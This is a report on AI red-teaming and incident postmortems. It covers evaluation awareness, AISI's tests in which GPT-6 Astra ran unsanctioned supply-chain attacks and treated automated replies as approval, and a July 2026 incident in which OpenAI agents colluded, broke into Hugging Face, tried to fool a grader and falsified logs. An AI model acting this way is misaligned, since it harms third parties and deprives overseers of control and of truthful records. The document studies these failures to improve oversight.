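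Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, while AISI tested a pre-release version with the filters against hacking switched off. Such differences in set-up can affect the results, as OpenAI's tests of office and browser tasks show. Without the standard instruction to ask before consequential actions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs. With the instruction, which users get by default, the rate was 8.0%. For Astra, the instruction lowered the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so testers can't apply the same correction to every model.

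The product can also change after the tests. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a system card appendix on "dots", which are agents that use Astra and run continuously. Such an agent makes many more attempts than a person in a chat window, which increases k in the formula.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. Researchers call this realization evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by counting the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. For the older GPT-5.5, the share was 27.7% at the high setting.

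In one of Apollo's tests, Astra worked on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models. It falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate with that explanation is at most 0.015%. Apollo still concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given the high awareness and the short testing period.

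Apollo's caution is justified even though the sample was large. Suppose that Astra recognised half of the 20,000 runs as tests and behaved well in those only because it recognised them. The other 10,000 would still be informative, and the bound would only double to 0.03%. But researchers can't identify the informative half. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, none of the 20,000 runs is informative.

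Developers can make their tests harder to recognise, as OpenAI tried to do by starting its replayed coding tasks from real conversations. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's environments but more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also had another model try to tell the original runs from the replays. It mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from perfect imitation. These checks make the comparison between Astra and Sol more credible, but they can't rule out that either model recognised a test without saying so.

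Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes that nothing around it is real, as Mythos 5 often did in the re-creation of AISI's July incident. Red-teaming results may therefore exaggerate a model's danger as well as hide it.

AISI's tests for sabotage of AI safety research may also miss what a model would do in other circumstances. In one set, AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI urged caution because of evaluation awareness and the narrow range of behaviours tested. In an earlier set, AISI found no sabotage by three other Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. To detect this, a tester would have to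 give the model a convincing opportunity. Anthropic has itself found that its pre-release audits gave no warning of a later incident.

### The GPT-6 Astra result

On September 28, 2026, AISI reported in a post that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's systems rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

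The 29.2% figure does not mean that Astra will do this in nearly a third of customers' security jobs. AISI designed the test around behaviour that models had already shown in real incidents. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI's filters against hacking, which should block such behaviour in the public product, were off. Other AI models simulated the whole environment by producing the responses to Astra's actions, so nothing real was at risk.

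The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI published AISI's results from a version of the test in which the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12.0%. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, the rate fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The 95% range around that second rate is about 0.05% to 1.4%, so somebody who sends out thousands of agents should expect some of them to ignore even the more explicit ban.

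The gap between 12.0% and 29.2% is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on 60 of 499 is about three percentage points. The two figures must come from different conditions or ways of counting. The tasks, the version of Astra or the definition of a completed attack may have changed. Either figure means little when quoted without its conditions.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its own judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but we can't tell how many from this test.

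The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol seems more informative than the percentage, because AISI tested the models on the same kind of task. But Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it behaves outside a test. AISI was still running experiments to settle this question when OpenAI published the card. AISI noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of bounds in real incidents.

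In AISI's test, Astra went out of scope more than four times as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test produced the opposite ranking. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier target outside the assignment. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from its tests that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope.

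Both results can be correct. OpenAI tempted Astra with one of two services planted in the test's own infrastructure, while AISI placed its targets on a simulated internet. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to match its planted-target test, though its training penalises cheating in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave the testing equipment alone without learning to respect other boundaries. OpenAI cautions that its result of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in the real world, and on September 9 it expanded the card's discussion of this limitation. If OpenAI had published only its own test, readers would have had good reason to think the problem was mostly solved.

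### The charge of "security theater"

In a 2024 paper, Michael Feffer and colleagues surveyed companies' AI red-teaming exercises and research papers on the subject. They found that practitioners disagreed about the purpose of red teaming, what to test and what to do with the results. They accepted that red teaming could be useful, but argued that offering it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", a display of precautions that reassures people without protecting them.

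A year later, Majumdar and colleagues still found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment of AI red teaming. They add that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a team could spend its time on ingenious prompts and miss a simple trick that an ordinary criminal would use. They also write that most AI experts overlook insider threats.

Red-teamers find serious faults that a benchmark would probably miss, which is the best reply to the charge. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two new security holes, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. When they combined the holes with a technique for hijacking the AI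 agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers that the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

Neither a benchmark of harmful prompts nor a conventional security scan that ignored the model would have found this weakness, because it lay in the connection between the model and ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues argue that parts that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and that attackers target the weakest part. They want AI red teams to adopt the rules and methods of computer security. Opponents reply that AI is changing too fast for borrowed procedures and that the wrong structure could hold the work back. The CAISI case supports Sinha and colleagues, at least for products built around an agent, because the testers needed expertise in both AI and computer security.

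The CAISI example proves that red teaming can find real faults, but it doesn't refute the complaint about clean results. Fixing a fault makes a product safer, even if the testers missed others. When a company cites a test that found nothing as proof of safety, the charge of theater is fair unless the company also reports the number of attempts, the conditions and the chance that the model recognised the test.

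Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it is often unclear how to look for failures that appear only in rare or critical situations. They also thought that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk at the time, or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. The incidents of summer 2026 made that judgement out of date. AISI then used what it had learned from such incidents to build the Astra test, and it believes others can scale up the method. But testers can build such a test only after some model has shown the behaviour. According to Help Net Security, AISI calls the search for failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

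## What a postmortem should contain

AISI's Astra test drew on knowledge of earlier incidents, and postmortems pass such knowledge on to people who weren't there. A postmortem should explain how the incident was discovered, what evidence survives, what happened and when, whom it affected, why it happened, and why the safeguards didn't stop it. It should also list corrective actions with owners and deadlines, and someone should later check whether the actions worked.

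### Detection, evidence, timeline and impact

A postmortem should begin with how the incident was discovered and how long it had been going on. If customers noticed it before the company's monitoring did, the postmortem should also explain why the monitoring didn't catch it first. This happens often. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Investigators should also look for earlier warnings that nobody acted on, such as a complaint that support staff closed as a one-off.

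Someone has to suspend routine deletion as soon as an incident comes to light, because evidence can disappear quickly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic by default stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer from the start when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

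The evidence preserved for a postmortem should cover the organisation as well as the model. Sidhu and colleagues include records of design changes after release, the risks the company had accepted, and who approved a change or could have escalated a concern. The postmortem should list any missing evidence, because gaps limit what anyone can conclude about causes.

The timeline needs separate dates for when the incident started, was detected, was contained and ended. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an "end date" could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, so it's safer to give both. They also mention that each date can be marked as known, estimated or unknown. A useful timeline starts well before the harm, with the decision that made it possible. In AISI's July incidents, that was the decision to allow open internet access.

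Google wants postmortems to quantify impact, and prefers an informed estimate to no figure. Without a figure, the team can't tell later whether a fix has made any difference. In an AI incident, a small group of people can suffer most of the harm, which an average wouldn't show, so the postmortem should describe that group separately.

### Root cause analysis and its fault

The best-known method of root cause analysis is the "five whys", which comes from the carmaker Toyota. The investigator asks why the problem occurred, then asks why about the answer, and continues for about five rounds. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, applies it to a hospital patient who received someone else's medicine:

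1. Why did the patient get the wrong medicine? Nobody checked the wristband.
2. Why not? The patient wasn't wearing one.
3. Why not? The wristband printer on the ward didn't work.
4. Why not? A label had jammed in it.
5. Why? The printer had a poor design.

The hospital would then buy a better printer. Card builds another chain from the same event. Two patients with similar names were in one room, and staff couldn't move them because too many nurses were off sick with norovirus. The virus had spread because staff skipped time-consuming hygiene rules in a culture of just getting the job done. This chain is equally valid, and a better printer would fix none of it. Card's full diagram of the case has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. A team that followed one chain and fixed its last link would address less than 3% of them.

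The last link in the causal chain may not be the best one to fix. Card argues that a barcode reader that stops nurses from giving medicine until they scan the patient's wristband would prevent more errors than a new printer.

Hospital investigators may also end their analysis early, at what *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) calls "a cause of mutual convenience", leaving out causes that the organisation considers beyond its remit or capacity. The badly designed printer is such a cause, since nobody at the hospital has to answer for it.

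Card listed the English health service among the promoters of the five whys, but its 2022 guidance, *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (NHS England and NHS Improvement), recommends the method only for a very superficial review of a simple problem, and not as a key technique for investigating incidents in complex systems. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), from Google, recommends the five whys, or another method, for choosing which causes to fix. The recommendations differ partly because they concern different kinds of incident. An engineer can often test each step in a five-whys explanation of a server crash by reproducing the fault, but nobody can yet do that reliably for an explanation of why a model chose one action over another.

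The alternative is to map several causes at once. In a causal tree, the investigator writes down every answer to each "why" and follows all of them. In Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), investigators start from a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system, then ask why each control failed to keep the system safe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists past uses of CAST on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. CAST uses the same kind of diagram as STPA, a method for finding hazards in advance, so a developer that had already analysed a model with STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly.

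Mapping every cause takes longer and can leave a team with 75 factors and no idea where to begin. Card argues that a team should identify all the key hazards, then fix each one or deliberately accept it. If the team records the hazards it accepts, later readers can at least see which ones the company knew about and chose not to fix.

### A framework for incidents with AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted this approach to AI agents with a framework that sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Investigators could use it, for example, after an agent reads a malicious web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger.

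System factors are the agent's fixed features: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In this case the scaffolding may have failed to filter the page. Contextual factors are specific to the job: the task, the tools and the information available. Here they include the hidden instructions on the page and perhaps access to more private data than the job required. The cognitive error may be that the agent treated text on the page as a command from its user.

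Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In their example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to grasp that subscriptions mean repeated charges, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or forget to handle errors. The labels describe observable behaviour and don't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

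Each class of cause needs different evidence. Because some of that evidence is private or commercially sensitive, Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer should keep for investigators who ask.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
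| System documentation | The exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, and links to public documents such as the system card | Training methods and data, test results, safeguards, and a log of what changed in each version |
| Tool details | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

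In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the same version of the model so that they can re-create the incident.

Ezell and colleagues use Microsoft 365 Copilot, which leaked confidential data after processing a malicious email, to show what happens without these records. Public information shows that Copilot's filters caught neither the email nor the outgoing data, but it doesn't show whether the model treated the hidden text as its user's request or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. A developer would probably fix the two faults differently. The model's written reasoning might settle the question, although Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

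The framework of Ezell and colleagues has no class for the company's own decisions. They describe an aviation scheme with separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but their own three classes cover only the agent and its surroundings. A rushed launch would appear, if at all, as background to a design choice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, treats organisational causes as no less important than technical ones. It notes that air-accident investigators almost always study the decisions behind a technical failure, such as maintenance schedules and training protocols. Anyone using Ezell and colleagues' framework should add a fourth heading for such decisions.

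### Failed safeguards, fixes and the later check

A postmortem should explain both why the model misbehaved and why nothing stopped it. For each safeguard that might have prevented the harm, it should state whether the safeguard was absent, switched off or ineffective, or whether someone overruled its warning. These failures need different fixes, since improving a filter won't help if staff had turned it off. The red-teaming record helps here because it shows whether anyone had tested the safeguard under similar conditions.

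Google's engineers have reviewed thousands of their company's postmortems. According to Lunney and colleagues, the most common shortcoming is that nobody follows up on the corrective actions. They recommend at least one action that would reduce the damage next time and one that would prevent a repeat, each with an owner and wording that makes clear when the work is finished. "Investigate monitoring" has no clear end, but a team can tell when it has added an alert for every case where the service returns more than 1% errors. Assigning priorities isn't enough to ensure follow-up. Google's teams closed urgent actions faster on average, but the second-highest-priority actions that were still open had been open almost as long as the lowest-priority ones.

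Hospitals have similar trouble. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of the actions that follow a root cause analysis. Even the actions they carry out may not prevent a repeat. In one hospital, a surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. The hospital responded with a new protocol, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient. Most of these measures relied on people being more careful. Peerally and colleagues find that investigators tend to choose such weak solutions over changes to equipment or working systems.

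Google's automation once erased the disks of an entire class of servers worldwide. An engineer had retried a failed job, and the software treated an empty list of machines as meaning all machines. Google then spent several weeks adding checks to the automation. It says those checks greatly reduced the extent of a similar incident three years later, but gives no figures.

A later check therefore has to confirm that someone made the change and that it works. For an AI agent, the team could re-create the situation from the saved logs and run the new version through it many times, with variations, as in the retest of a red-teaming finding. The postmortem should set a date for this check, because otherwise the fix won't be properly tested until the next incident.

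### OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o

Two company accounts from 2025 can be checked against this list. Both describe faulty launches or updates, which are simpler than an incident such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

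The training changes that OpenAI suspected included a new reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

The best part of the account explains why the launch went ahead. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", though sycophancy was not an explicit part of their hands-on testing. OpenAI had to choose between these subjective doubts and its favourable results. It launched because of the positive signals from the trial, which it later called the wrong decision.

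The trial was a weak check because OpenAI's trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the new reward had trained the model to earn that feedback. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would probably do well in such a trial.

The model's flattery can be traced to the reward signals, and its release to a review process that gave too little weight to testers' doubts. OpenAI's shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training techniques, system prompts and guardrails. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin" but thought OpenAI's later, fuller account resembled a good postmortem of an outage.

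In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the trial figures look good. It was also adding tests for sycophancy and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases. None of the promises has a named owner or a deadline. The account also gives no estimate of how many people received harmful answers, although OpenAI had said in its first post that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

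### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. Three separate faults in the systems that ran the models overlapped, though the models had not changed.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed on September 4, on the last platform by September 18 |
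| A wrong setting on one type of server | August 25 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Reversed on September 2 |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | August 25 or 26 (the account gives both dates) | The model sometimes lost the most probable next word | Reversed on September 4 for one model and September 12 for another |

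Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. On August 29, a routine change in how it spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong place. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because a small drop in a benchmark score is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose that a model that is working properly gets 80% of a 1,000-question benchmark right. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong server and every one of those answers was wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. The real effect was probably smaller, since Anthropic found that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.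 When misrouting peaked at 16%, the same test would have shown a drop of almost 13 points, but only if its questions had passed through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

A low average also obscured how unevenly the fault affected users. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further by restricting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

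The investigation of the compiler bug stopped too soon. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and it added a workaround. The following August, engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then reached customers. If the engineers had treated the mismatch as only one possible cause, they might have kept the workaround until they had tested the others.

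Anthropic's account is stronger than OpenAI's on dates and impact, and some of its fixes are easy to verify, such as a new test for unexpected characters. But its plans for better evaluations and debugging tools also lack owners and deadlines, and it includes little about who approved the changes or how much time they had. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log on its public status page, marks the incident as resolved on September 17, the day the postmortem appeared. Either company may have a fuller internal version, but outsiders can't use the published ones to check whether the promised work was done.

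### Near misses and blame

Both companies were explaining faults that had already reached their customers. Developers can learn the same lesson from a near miss, without the harm. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Inconsistent definitions of an incident add to the problem. The OECD and the EU's AI Act require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts "near harm".

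Some researchers want the law to require reports of near misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing is better for near misses, because a broad legal duty could bury serious reports under minor ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but a near miss caused by a hurried decision or a badly staffed night shift doesn't clearly fit any of those categories.

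A high volume of reports is a much bigger concern for regulators than for a developer keeping its own records. A company can write a one-page postmortem for every near miss, whatever it later tells the authorities. Google's postmortem form includes a section on where the team got lucky, which encourages people to record harm that almost happened.

A near miss may have only one or two witnesses, so the company often depends on them to speak up. Blameless reporting helps most in these cases, but it can also discourage questions about managers. Google gives the example of a vice president who says after an outage that someone must have known beforehand that the plan was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. Google considers this blameful and suggests asking instead whether there were warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them.

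The vice president's question would have been a good one in the GPT-4o case. Some testers did have doubts, and the people who approved the launch gave those doubts too little weight. OpenAI admits this, but writes throughout that "we" decided. Readers don't learn which role had the final say, how that person heard about the testers' doubts, or whether a deadline or a competitor's plans influenced the decision.

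A postmortem can answer those questions without naming or punishing anyone. It can identify the role that made the decision and explain what information that person had, what pressures they faced and who could have objected. Lunney and colleagues advise investigators to ask how the company could give people better information for their decisions. That advice applies to vice presidents as much as to engineers.

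Some conduct deserves blame. Peerally and colleagues argue that most errors come from faulty systems, but that it is wrong to ignore accountability when investigators find neglect or blatant rule violations. They would separate investigation from discipline, as aviation does, and set rules for when investigators must refer a case. They also warn that hierarchy and working relationships can influence what an internal report includes. An engineer may feel safe describing her own mistake but hesitate to write that her director ignored a warning, so someone who doesn't report to that director should investigate the decision.

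## The Hugging Face incident as two reports recorded it

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company investigated both the agents' behaviour and its own response. It also brought in outside investigators, who examined only the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, and they were joined by a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and the outside findings came out in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

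### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and the filters against hacking were off, as in AISI's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in, but an unreleased research model did most of it.

To let agents install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found that they could leave notes for one another in the store. They also found a way through it to the internet. Many of the agents were stuck. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

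Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. On July 10, one of them found 14 working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

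OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's own network set off an investigation. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on July 21.

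### The missed signals

OpenAI had several earlier chances to discover what its agents were doing.

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response | Days before the July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message on the board, asking others for a missing file | None recorded | 68 |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None recorded | 54 |
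| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 22 |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has had administrator access to Artifactory | They take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it | 14 |
| July 7 | The rebuilt Artifactory is running | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 12 |

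The alert that led OpenAI to shut the test down came 68 days after the first message. A team had seen the board after about two weeks, and a monitoring tool had raised an alert after 46 days. OpenAI's detection was patchy, but it gave people reason to act sooner.

OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. If either group had written even a one-page near-miss report, the people who decided on the restart might have read it.

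The rebuild wiped the message board, the clearest sign of the problem, as a side effect, but the agents could still find new ways to communicate. They reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's data began, and set up a new board later that day.

Even on July 19, OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, from the alert at 12:03 UTC until 17:37. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved one of the hacking challenges in the intended way.

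### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI's technical report gives no count of the agents involved. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

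According to METR, the agents had worked out the correct answers to their tasks within hours by cheating. But the public ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't earned. They spent most of their later work trying to fool this grader, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

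OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not stop an agent that already has them and is trying to study the grader. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to METR's view, because in it OpenAI acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer.

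METR also reports that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and carried on anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), although both were using a computer that agents had hacked. METR's search found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none in which it tried to.

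The two reports seem to conflict about whether the transcripts are reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All of these cases were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log from the transcripts it gave METR, but neither report explains this. If agents can alter the record of their actions, investigators need another record that the agents cannot reach.

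Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so METR gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those copies made mistakes that METR took some time to catch, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages depend mostly on text searches and are fairly reliable. METR also believes that agents in its collection wrote 99 of 100 messages it picked at random. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of which agents took part. The findings about motive are even less certain. In one sample of 100 agents, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 97 as seeking information about the grader and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, but METR had no time to check those labels in detail.

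| Subject | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | Almost entirely July 7 to July 13 |
| The agents | What they did, step by step, and which model did it | How many took part, how they organised themselves and what they wrote in their reasoning |
| The harm | Effects on Hugging Face, other outside services and OpenAI itself | An outline of the attack on Hugging Face |
| Warnings and response | Alerts, decisions and containment | Not examined |
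| Corrective actions | A four-part plan | Not examined |
| Doubts about the evidence | Few | A long discussion of missing data and possible errors |

The account of the missed signals relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements. The May sightings fell outside the dates that OpenAI had set for METR. Although the June 27 alert was within those dates, METR's job did not include assessing how staff responded to it.

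### OpenAI's report as a postmortem

The timeline is the strongest part of the report. A table at the end has nearly 70 entries, most timed to the minute. It begins well before the harm, on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory. OpenAI also gives separate times for detection and the start of containment, describes the impact in detail, and says that responders preserved Artifactory's storage on July 5.

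But the table leaves out the internal team's observation in May, the June 27 alert, the advice not to stop the test, and the decision to resume on July 7. OpenAI mentions the first three in the body of the report and gives the date of the restart there. The table's title refers to "key technical events", which may explain the omissions. Still, a reader who relied on the table would see the agents' actions in great detail but hardly any of the decisions that allowed the agents to continue.

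OpenAI gives a better account of the safeguards that failed. It had deliberately switched off the filters against hacking. Its network controls were on, but the agents got around them. The companion post adds that the programs OpenAI uses to monitor models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI also reports that a safeguard worked on June 27 but people discounted its warning, though it does not explain why they did.

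Allspaw's "second story" is missing for every important human decision in the incident. A reader can't tell what the on-call staff knew that day, whether they could have stopped a test on their own authority, or whether anyone was under pressure to finish it. OpenAI also doesn't identify the role of whoever approved the July 7 restart.

OpenAI comes closest to an explanation when it writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. In its page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says that it at first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue. It may have seen the events of July 5 in a similar way. OpenAI competently closed the hole and restored the service, as a security team does after finding an intruder. It would have had more reason to keep the tests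 off if it had asked why its own models had broken in.

Besides pausing some training, OpenAI set out a plan of action in four parts:

- **Containment.** High-risk tests may no longer have direct or indirect access to the live internet, and two independent layers of network controls surround them.
- **Monitoring.** Programs will read the reasoning and actions of models that use tools, with the goal of covering every such workload.
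- **Alignment.** OpenAI will test for misbehaviour throughout a model's development, including in models it never intends to release, and set thresholds for intervening during training.
- **Incident response.** A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may stop a test or approve its return.

The most useful measure gives responders 30 minutes after a severe alert to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a sufficient reason under the new rule. It is unclear whether the rule would have applied that day, because it covers only the most severe alerts and OpenAI was still working out its severity levels.

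None of the four parts of the plan has a named owner or a deadline. OpenAI lists many measures under "Changes made", but some are ones it "is developing" or "will" carry out, including the tool for quickly shutting down tests across the company. It also promises to specify which teams must respond to future incidents, but doesn't say who will complete the repairs after this one. Two internal safety bodies, one of them a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, reviewed the work, but the report does not give their conclusions. Without a deadline, readers don't know when to check whether the plan is finished, a weakness shared by OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o.

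### Would current monitoring have caught it?

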